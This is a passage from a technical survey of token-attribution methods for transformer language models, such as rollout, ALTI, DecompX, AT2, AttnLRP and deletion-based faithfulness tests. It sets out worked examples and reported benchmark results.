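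*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout but states that words such as "influence" refer to the product of rollout's matrices, not to how the model's hidden vectors change. The matrices leave out vector lengths and the feed-forward blocks, and they give the residual connection a fixed weight of one half in every layer.

### Adding the rest of the layer

The fixed half is easy to replace, because the residual connection is one more vector in the sum. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) splits each position's output from an encoder layer into one vector per input token and uses the vectors' lengths in place of attention weights. To account for the first residual connection, it adds position $i$'s own input vector to the contribution from token $i$. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the standard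 deviation is fixed at its value from the actual run, normalisation is linear, and the method can apply it to each token's contribution separately. GlobEnc includes both normalisation steps and the second residual connection, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers as rollout does. It leaves out the feed-forward block, except for that block's effect on the standard deviation in the second normalisation, because the nonlinear activation function can't be split into one part per token.

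Modarressi and colleagues compared the scores with a gradient × input norm on BERT classifiers. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, original rollout had a rank correlation of −0.24 with this norm. Replacing weights with vector lengths raised it to 0.48, and using the actual residual vectors instead of the fixed half raised it to 0.73. Adding only the first normalisation step lowered it to −0.21, while adding both gave GlobEnc's 0.77. Including more of the layer's computation therefore does not always improve the correlation. Agreement with gradients is also a weak standard, because gradients have faults of their own.

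GlobEnc also relies on length, which ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (0, 3), (0, −3) and (2, 1). The first two are the longest, but they cancel, and the sum is the third vector. ALTI, the method of Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, scores each contribution by how close it lies to the sum. If $T_i(x_j)$ is token $j$'s contribution to the attention block's output $y_i$, its share is

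$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)} .$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up absolute values, so a few unusually large coordinates affect it less than they affect the ordinary length. For numbers that add up to 10, such as 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the three vectors above, they are 0, 0 and 1. The formula loses some information about each token's effect. The first token scores 0 even though removing its vector alone would change the sum from (2, 1) to (2, −2), and no token can get a negative score.

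ALTI accounts for the attention heads, the first residual connection and the first normalisation, and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. It omits the feed-forward block and the classifier. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scored words from SST-2 sentences and measured the fall in BERT's confidence. The average fall was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc, 0.223 for the better version of Integrated Gradients and 0.317 for ALTI. The gain comes mostly from using closeness, since ALTI still scored 0.300 with the ordinary length in its formula, while ranking contributions by their length alone scored 0.134. ALTI also came first on the other three datasets. Its largest relative lead was on Yelp reviews, where the paper reports two scores for it, 0.255 and 0.221, both well above the next best method's 0.118. FlashTrace, a later method for long outputs, builds on ALTI.

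Another way to include the whole layer is to intervene in it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer and measures how much the layer's outputs change. The method doesn't need to decompose the feed-forward block, because the altered vectors pass through it. But combining results across layers still requires a method like rollout.

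Multiplying one number per pair of tokens loses information. Suppose half of the vector at "black" comes from "dog", and a head in the next layer reads only the part that encodes colour. Rollout passes half of that head's credit to "dog" anyway. DecompX, which Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, developed a year after GlobEnc, avoids this by carrying the vectors themselves. Each hidden vector stays divided into one part per input token,

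$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k} ,$$

and the method passes every part through every layer. At the start, each position consists entirely of its own token. An attention head mixes the parts with the same weights and matrices that it applies to the full vectors.

For the feed-forward block, DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point where the unit actually operated. If a unit's total input is $z$ and its output is $\phi(z)$, DecompX multiplies every token's part by

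$$\theta = \frac{\phi(z)}{z} .$$

The parts then add up to the correct output. This is also the multiplier that DeepLIFT would use with a reference of zero. The approximation can miss inhibition. If two tokens contribute 3 and −5 to a ReLU unit, the total is −2 and the output is 0, so both parts are 0 even though the second token kept the unit off.

DecompX applies the same steps to the classifier, giving each token one signed score per class. When the biases are divided among the tokens, the scores for a class add up to its logit. In a language model, the output matrix would replace the classifier, and each token would get separate scores for "noir" and "blanc".

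Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scored tokens at several rates in texts given to BERT classifiers. The average falls in the predicted class's probability were:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward block | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
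| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

ALTI scored below both gradient methods on MNLI and QNLI, two tasks with pairs of texts, although it had won every comparison in its own paper. DecompX had the best results throughout the table, but it was the only method with signed scores. The gradient scores had been reduced to norms, which can rank a word highly because it opposes the prediction. Masking that word raises the prediction's probability and worsens the method's result. In the ablations, removing the classifier step, and the signs with it, worsened results more than removing the feed-forward block or the biases. Comparing DecompX with the signed dot product would show how much of its lead comes from the decomposition.

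Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test GPT-2 or T5. Memory is one obstacle, because each position needs a vector for every input token. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, each layer needs about 4 billion numbers, half of which are zero in a causal decoder.

GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX hold the attention weights fixed. If the layer-norm standard deviations and activation slopes are also held constant, the network is linear, and DecompX's scores before it distributes the biases are the gradient × input scores of that linear network. These methods credit a token for the content a head takes from it, but not for making the head attend to another token. If "French" mattered only because it made a head attend to "black", all of its credit would go to "black".

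*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) makes the same assumption but applies it to decoders, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The method starts with the vector at the final position of the last layer and uses ALTI's closeness measure to score everything that flows into it, treating the feed-forward block's output as a single contribution. It keeps the connections that score above a threshold, follows them down, and repeats the process at the positions they lead to. This produces a graph of the important connections rather than a list of token scores.

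The threshold can hide evidence spread across many tokens. At a threshold of 0.04, a hundred connections worth 0.01 each disappear, even though together they account for the whole vector. The graph also explains the final hidden vector rather than a particular output token. To isolate a task, Ferrando and Voita compare the graphs for two kinds of prompt. The first kind mentions Mary and John and then has John hand a drink to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". The second kind uses three different names. GPT-2's graphs for the first kind consisted largely of attention heads that earlier intervention studies had identified. Several general-purpose heads also appeared, but these dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the result for the second kind.

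The method needs one forward pass per prompt. It took 5 seconds for 50 prompts of this kind, while an automated search that replaces activations one by one took 8 minutes. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method to study multilingual models, reports that it doesn't require carefully matched pairs of prompts but tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

Some users avoid the computation needed to decompose a large model by scoring its prompt with a small one. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) computed GlobEnc and DecompX scores with a 110-million-parameter BERT model and deleted the lowest-scored tokens before giving the prompt to Llama 3. The scores describe what BERT used, and Llama may need other words. With 80% of the tokens left, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a classification task fell only slightly, from 0.949 to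 0.942 with GlobEnc and 0.936 with DecompX. Its accuracy on mathematical reasoning fell from 0.786 to 0.500 with GlobEnc and 0.652 with DecompX. With half the tokens left, GlobEnc was better for classification and DecompX for reasoning, so DecompX's consistent lead on BERT's own predictions did not transfer to Llama.

### Learning which heads to count

The methods so far derive each head's contribution from the model's internal vectors. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which instead learns from experiments how well each head's attention weights predict the effect of removing text. AT2 has one coefficient per head, or 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B.

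Training starts with prompts and the model's answers. For each answer, AT2 draws random subsets of the prompt's tokens, keeping each token with probability one half, and hides the rest with an attention mask. It then records the probability that the model assigns to the original answer. Hiding many tokens at once also helps measure the effect of redundant clues. In the prompt about Rex, hiding one mention of "black" matters only when the other is hidden too. That happens half the time, so hiding either mention has an average effect of one half instead of zero.

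AT2 next collects the attention weights from the unaltered run. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, it averages the weight that a source $s_i$, such as a token or a sentence, receives over the tokens of the answer. Call this average $\bar{a}_{lh}(s_i)$. The source's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, \bar{a}_{lh}(s_i) ,$$

and the prediction for a random subset is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain. Training adjusts the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ until these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, which AT2 first converts to a log-odds scale. A head whose attention goes mostly to a sink can end up with a coefficient near zero, while a head that finds the relevant facts gets a large one.

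To explain a new answer, the analyst needs only its attention weights and the stored coefficients. In the example at the end of the last section, the first head gave "French" a weight of 0.018 and "black" 0.002, while the second gave them 0.09 and 0.81. With coefficients of 0.1 for the first head and 2 for the second, "French" scores 0.18 and "black" 1.62.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 random subsets each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Methods that fit a separate set of scores to every answer don't need this training, but they need at least 32 forward passes per answer for similar quality. AT2 therefore saves compute overall only after about 2,000 answers, or about 250 if the alternative uses 256 passes per answer. Running the ablations directly is better for explaining only a handful of answers.

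Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass, even when it had to recompute attention weights that the model had not stored. These figures imply that a backward pass took about four times as long as a forward pass, whereas in Liu and colleagues' leaner setup the backward pass was faster. AT2's speed advantage over gradients may therefore depend a lot on the implementation, unlike its advantage over repeated ablation.

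They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using summaries and answers based on supplied documents. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, where they scored the intermediate reasoning as well as the context. They measured how much the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scored sources, and how well the predicted effects of random removals correlated with the actual effects. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient norm. It performed comparably to fitting each answer separately with a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. The separate fits used between 32 and 256 ablations.

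Both measures score how well a method predicts the effect of removal, which AT2 is trained to do and the gradient norm is not. The comparison also left out signed gradients, Integrated Gradients and the decomposition methods. The result that AT2 matches separate ablations is more informative, because the ablations optimise the same quantity for each answer individually.

The coefficients were fairly robust to the choice of training data. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on examples from the task, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences. On HotpotQA, where each question comes with several irrelevant passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers. This helped more than selecting them by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question.

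AT2 gives each head the same coefficient in every text, so it can't account for a head that matters in some prompts but not in others. The coefficient also can't correct for differences in vector length between tokens that the same head attends to. Each new model needs its own training run. When training isn't practical, an analyst can use MACS, a 2025 heuristic that scores tokens from attention with a fixed rule.

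## Combining attention, gradients and relevance propagation

AT2 learns one coefficient per head and uses it for every text. A gradient can supply a new coefficient for each text, token and target. The attention weight shows where a head read, and the gradient shows whether what it read there mattered to the target. Two methods from 2021 multiply the two signals: Grad-SAM, by Barkan and colleagues, and the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf in *Generic Attention-model Explainability*. For the weight $a_{ij}$ with which position $i$ reads position $j$, and a target $f$, the score is

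$$s_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}}\right) .$$

A head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, so the derivative of the target with respect to $a_{ij}$ is $g_i \cdot v_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the target at that output. The product inside the brackets is therefore $g_i \cdot (a_{ij} v_j)$, which is gradient × input applied to the weighted value vector. It depends on the length of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues' score does, and also on whether the vector points in a direction that raises the target.

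Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.7 to the opening marker, 0.2 to "black" and 0.1 to "is". If the target is the logit of "noir" and the derivatives are 0.1, 3 and −1, the products of weight and derivative are 0.07, 0.6 and −0.1, and taking the maximum with 0 changes the last one to 0. If the target is the logit of "blanc", the attention weights are the same, but the derivative for "black" might be −2, and "black" would then score 0.

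Grad-SAM averages these scores over heads and layers. Chefer and colleagues average them over the heads of each layer and then trace them through the layers. If $S_l$ is the matrix of averaged scores in layer $l$, they start with the identity matrix $R = I$ and update it from the first layer to the last:

$$R \leftarrow R + S_l R .$$

The first term represents the residual connection. Rollout always gives attention half of each position's credit, whereas here a layer adds nothing if its heads had no positive effect on the target, and an attention sink with short value vectors adds very little.

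The scores keep some of gradients' faults. For the redundant mentions of "black" in the prompt about Rex, the gradient is zero, so the product is zero too, however much attention they get. The derivative also describes a change in one weight alone, which the softmax doesn't allow because the weights must add up to 1. Taking the maximum with zero also hides any token that counted against the output.

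### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapt this idea to text generation. Their method, Grad-ELLM, explains the logit $l_t$ of the next token at each decoding step. In a given layer, let $o$ be the attention block's output at the last position. The gradient assigns a weight to each channel $c$, meaning each entry of that vector:

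$$w_c = \frac{\partial l_t}{\partial o_c} .$$

The score of token $i$ in that layer is

$$H_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right) ,$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's value vector and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the token. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, this would be the attention-times-gradient score for the last position. Huang and Chan instead take the similarities between the query and the keys and rescale them to run from 0 to 1:

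$$\lambda_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i - \min_m q \cdot k_m}{\max_m q \cdot k_m - \min_m q \cdot k_m} .$$

Rescaling the similarities instead of applying a softmax makes a big difference when attention is concentrated on one token. If three tokens have similarities of 8, 4 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, while rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. Huang and Chan want the map to include tokens that resemble the one the head attended to, since these probably carry similar information. But the second token's value vector made up under 2% of the mixture the head used, and Grad-ELLM gives that token half the weight of the first, so the scores partly reflect information the head could have used but mostly didn't.

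Grad-ELLM adds up the layer scores and normalises the total. Its derivation treats the logit as a sum of contributions from the attention outputs and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. The method also uses only the attention from the last position, so everything in the vector at "black" counts towards the word "black", even if earlier layers moved information about "dog" there. Huang and Chan tried including 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and picked the best number for each dataset and model using their own faithfulness metrics, so there is no tested default for a new task.

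### Relevance through a linear layer

Gradient-based scores don't have to add up to the target's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts from that value and divides it. Each unit near the output holds a share of the logit, called its relevance, and passes it back to the units that fed it. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the rule as

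$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the output. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Take inputs of 2 and 1 that feed two outputs:

$$z_1 = 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 1 = 10, \qquad z_2 = 3 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 = 5 .$$

Let the target be $z_1 + 2 z_2 = 20$, so each output has a relevance of 10. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the first input gets 6/10 of the first output's relevance and 6/5 of the second's, for a score of 6 + 12 = 18. The second input gets 4/10 and −1/5, for a score of 4 − 2 = 2. The scores add up to the target value of 20. The derivatives are 9 and 2 and the inputs are 2 and 1, so gradient × input gives the same scores.

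Bias terms receive part of the relevance, so the token scores add up exactly to the logit only in a model without biases. Assigning relevance to biases can hide redundant evidence. For example, the network for the prompt about Rex can be written as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both clues are present, the ReLU outputs zero, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and both clues score zero.

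### Attention, softmax and normalisation

A transformer also contains nonlinear operations. For an activation function in the feed-forward block, the usual rule passes the unit's relevance back unchanged. Normalisation needs more care. If a step divides a vector by its length, doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so the derivative in the direction of the vector is zero. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 0.6 after division. If that entry is the target, gradient × input gives the two input entries scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 instead of 0.6. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali et al., 2022) holds the standard deviation constant, as GlobEnc does. In this simplified example, that means treating the length as fixed at 5, which gives scores of 0.6 and 0.

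Relevance is harder to divide between attention weights and values, since both depend on the text. Suppose a weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 5, and the result of 3 has a relevance of 3. Ali and colleagues treat the weight as a constant and give all 3 to the value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) gives 1.5 to each factor. Plain gradient × input would give 3 to each, which counts the product twice.

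The relevance that AttnLRP gives to the attention weights must then pass through the softmax to the scores $u_i$ that produced them. The rule is

$$R_{u_i} = u_i \left( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j} \right) ,$$

which is gradient × input for this one operation. Each score is a product of a query and a key, and AttnLRP again gives half the relevance to each. Unlike DecompX and other methods that hold attention constant, AttnLRP can therefore give "French" some credit for making a head attend to "black". How much "French" gets depends partly on the convention of splitting products in half.

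The softmax rule also loses relevance. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If those weights have relevances of 2 and 0, the rule passes 0.48 and 0 back to the scores, so about three quarters of the relevance is lost. Arras and colleagues compare this loss to a bias, because the softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. The result is also partly arbitrary, because adding 1 to both scores changes the relevances to 0.72 and −0.24 even though the attention weights stay the same.

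### One modified backward pass

Early software for these methods replaced the backward computation of every layer. Arras and colleagues prove that an analyst can get the same scores from ordinary gradient × input by changing a few operations in the forward pass. The changes leave every output as it was but freeze some quantities, so the backward pass treats them as constants. For AttnLRP's rule for products, the change is

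$$\hat{z} = 0.5\, a v + [0.5\, a v]_{\text{frozen}} .$$

The value of $\hat{z}$ is still $av$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is now $0.5v$, so multiplying by $a$ gives half of the product, as the rule requires. The other operations work similarly:

| Operation | Attention held constant | AttnLRP | Change to the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Proportional shares | Same | None |
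| Activation $\phi(z)$ | Relevance passes unchanged | Same | Write as $z$ times the frozen ratio $\phi(z)/z$ |
| Normalisation | Standard deviation is constant | Same | Freeze the standard deviation |
| Weights × values | All to the values | Half to each | Freeze the weights, or half the product |
| Softmax | Not used | Gradient × input | None |
| Queries × keys | Not used | Half to each | Freeze half the product |

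The analyst then runs one forward pass, runs one backward pass from the target, and takes the dot product of each embedding with its gradient. The linear layers need no $\epsilon$ because they involve no division by a small number. Over 1,000 sentences, this version of AttnLRP was typically 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original software on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

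When attention is held constant, relevance propagation freezes the same quantities as DecompX, so the two methods give the same token scores except for how they treat biases. Relevance propagation needs much less memory because it stores only one gradient per position, but it has to run again for each target.

### A test with known evidence

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject–verb agreement. A model that reads "The dogs near the house" should continue with "are" rather than "is" because the subject is "dogs". They used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and the verb. The target was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They used a parser to identify the subject and counted only sentences that the model got right. The following table gives the share of sentences in which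 the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, attention constant | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
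| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* introduced ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit among the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and then traces only the attention part back to the tokens. It did best on GPT-2 but fell well behind AttnLRP on Llama. In the Llama examples that Arras and colleagues show, it gives high scores to the opening marker. They could not explain why the methods rank differently on model families with similar components. An analyst therefore can't assume that the best method for one model will be the best for another.

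Gradient × input performed close to random on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama. The same formula did far better once the operations in the previous table were modified. Much of its poor performance therefore comes from how ordinary gradients pass through attention, activations and normalisation.

This test compares scores with annotations, which Jacovi and Goldberg advised against because a model may use words other than the annotated ones. The objection is weaker here because the model had to choose the right verb despite a misleading noun nearby, so it probably used the subject. Other words, such as "many" or "these", can still reveal the subject's number, and a faithful score would mark them as important too. The annotations also have to be correct. An earlier version of this test always marked the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting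 the annotations raised the average reciprocal of the subject's rank from about 0.60 to 0.81 for ALTI-Logit on the small GPT-2 model. Two of the researchers also developed AttnLRP, though their results on GPT-2 favour competing methods.

### Comparison with removing one token

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well relevance scores predict the effect of removing a token. In a purely linear network, the two are identical. Using a BERT model and two sets of film reviews, they masked each token in turn and correlated the change in the predicted logit with the token's score. On SST, which has short texts, the average correlation was 0.52 for relevance scores computed with attention held constant and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the averages were 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about zero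 on both datasets.

They then switched from AttnLRP's rules to constant attention in only some of the layers. The correlation improved most when they changed the middle and later layers. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. But holding attention constant removes both the softmax rule and the even split between weights and values, so the experiment can't show which causes the difference.

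The split is a problem partly because it depends on how the calculation is written. You et al. use the example $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the model first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 and the intermediate product each receive a relevance of 12, and the intermediate product's share is then divided into 6 each for the 2 and the 3. If the model first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. In both cases, setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. DeepLIFT has the same weakness with the two networks of ReLU units.

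To test this on trained weights, You et al. built a small image classifier whose attention has no softmax, so the order of multiplication doesn't affect its output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, so the result doesn't show how much the problem affects real language models.

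Agreement with leave-one-out scores is also a questionable goal. You et al. ran deletion tests, removing tokens from highest score to lowest and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. On SST the gap was 0.83 for AttnLRP, 0.79 for relevance with constant attention and 0.78 for leave-one-out scores. On IMDB the gaps were 6.36, 6.75 and 3.14, so ranking tokens by their individual effects was much worse on long reviews than ranking them by either kind of relevance. Redundancy would explain this, since a review usually expresses its opinion several times. Neither AttnLRP nor constant attention did better on both datasets, and the tests cover only BERT.

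### Relevance for positions

A model needs the order of its tokens to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that relevance propagation had ignored positional information. In models such as GPT-2, the first layer receives the sum of a word embedding and a position vector. Their rule divides the relevance of each coordinate of this sum between the word and the position in proportion to what each contributed. If the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1 to a coordinate with a relevance of 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2.

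Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues therefore collect position relevance separately in each layer. They apply AttnLRP's rule for products, which assigns the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. If attention were held constant, no relevance would reach the queries and keys. The method then sums only the positive parts of the position relevance over all layers and adds the sum to the token's ordinary score, so the final scores no longer add up to the logit.

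They tested the scores by restoring or removing tokens in order of relevance and comparing the model's output with its original output. Adding position relevance reduced the error in the restoring test from 7.63 to 6.52 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to classify IMDB reviews. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3 on multiple-choice questions and from 41.7 to 40.5 on predicting the next token of Wikipedia text.

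For the smaller TinyLlama, the full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92. The paper also claims a 51% improvement for this model, which comes from a variant that uses position relevance alone. In the removal test with the same model, the full method's error was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.08 against 4.03.

Position relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP in many of the tests, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that positions carry an important signal. This is hard to establish for rotary encoding, because the rotation is assigned a fixed half of the relevance of a token's query and key, which also depend on the word itself. The results also depend on how relevance is summed across layers. Without the separate positive sums, one measure on Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Summing the ordinary query and key relevance in the same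 way, without any reference to position, would show whether the gain comes from positions or from the summation.

### Rules for operations instead of models

Relevance propagation has also been hard to use because it depends on model-specific code. The original AttnLRP software contains a modified copy of each model it supports, so a new architecture requires another copy. The version by Arras and colleagues is simpler, but someone still has to find and change the right operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which defines rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Libraries that compute gradients already record these operations in a graph, and DynamicLRP follows the graph backward.

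The graph stores only the values needed to calculate gradients. The derivatives of $a + b$ are both 1, so the library doesn't keep $a$ or $b$, but a relevance rule needs them to calculate how much relevance each receives. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it postpones dividing the relevance and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct $a$ and $b$. It then completes the postponed steps.

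DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the computation graphs of 15 models, including Llama, Qwen and the state-space model Mamba. Coverage means only that a rule exists, not that it assigns relevance well. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate their approach with a rule for addition that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each input. If $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, this rule splits a relevance of 2 into 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, whereas the linear rule gives 3 and −1. The absolute rule therefore gives $b$ positive relevance even though $b$ lowered the sum, which matters in a transformer because every residual connection is an addition.

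On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a deletion test and processed 9.7 images per second to AttnLRP's 6.0, but it used 1.6 GB of memory to AttnLRP's 0.96 GB. Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on text using questions whose answers are passages in a supplied document. The highest-scored token was inside the model's chosen answer 97.5% of the time for RoBERTa and 98.6% for Flan-T5. This is a weak test of an explanation, because a high score on a token in the answer doesn't show which other words led the model to choose that answer. They did not test whether the scores were faithful on any decoder-only language model.

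## How importance scores are tested and what the tests found

A deletion test shows what happens to a prediction without the highlighted tokens. DeYoung and colleagues call the fall in the predicted class's probability comprehensiveness. They also measure sufficiency, the fall when the model sees only the highlighted tokens $r$. With $m(x)_j$ again standing for the probability,

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

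Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the model's output a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only them lowers it little. The two measures can disagree when clues are redundant. Suppose a method highlights only the first clue in the network $y = \min(i_1 + i_2, 1)$ from the Rex example. Removing that clue leaves $y$ at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, which looks like a failure. Keeping only that clue also leaves $y$ at 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is a perfect result.

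For continuous scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They compared attention, gradients and LIME on text classifiers, taking the attention scores from a final layer that combines the token vectors into one. On five of the benchmark's datasets, BERT and a recurrent network produced those vectors. The comprehensiveness scores on these five, covering film reviews, fact-checking, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and sentence pairs, were:

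| Method | Reviews | FEVER | MultiRC | CoS-E | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.124 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.223 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.072 | 0.081 |

LIME has an advantage in this test because it fits its scores to the model's predictions on altered texts similar to those the test uses. Attention barely beat random scores on three of the five datasets. On each of the benchmark's seven datasets, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, but it agreed best with human annotators on five of them. A comparison with annotations would therefore have favoured attention, even though it did worst on deletion.

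Both measures share a weakness that made Sundararajan and colleagues distrust deletion tests. The model was not trained on texts with half their words missing, so it may simply be handling strange input badly. Comparing each method with random deletion partly controls for this, since random deletion also damages the text. But the damage may not be equal, because random deletion often removes articles and commas, while a method that picks out verbs may leave much odder sentences.

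### Retraining after masking

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution for image classifiers, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester masks the highest-scored part of every input in both the training and test data, then trains a new model on the masked training data. The new model has been trained on masked inputs, so if it performs badly, the masking probably removed useful information.

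Redundancy can also make ROAR underrate a method whose scores are correct. If a method gives a high score only to the first mention of "black" in texts like the one about Rex, the new model can learn to use the second mention, and its accuracy stays high even though the scores were correct for the old model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after every round of training, a procedure they call Recursive ROAR. Because the new model relies on the second mention, a faithful method now gives that mention a high score, and the next round masks it. On an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same signal, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not.

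Recomputing helps only if the method first finds one of the two mentions. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, so the first rounds may mask everything else.

Each round masks another 10% of the tokens, which gives a curve of performance against the share masked. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a share $r$ by importance, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same share at random. The summary score, up to the approximation of the areas by sums, is

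$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\, dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\, dr} .$$

A score of 100% would mean that masking the first few tokens destroyed all the performance that depends on the text. A score of zero means the method did no better than random masking, and a negative score means it did worse.

Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on eight datasets, using both the recurrent classifier from the 2019 attention dispute and RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They left out attention for RoBERTa because there is no single way to combine its many heads. The table gives RACU in percent for five of the datasets, averaged over five training runs.

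| Model and method | SNLI | SST | IMDB | Diabetes | bAbI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent: attention | 36.5 | 15.7 | 29.8 | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| Recurrent: gradient norm | 18.7 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 57.4 | 73.0 |
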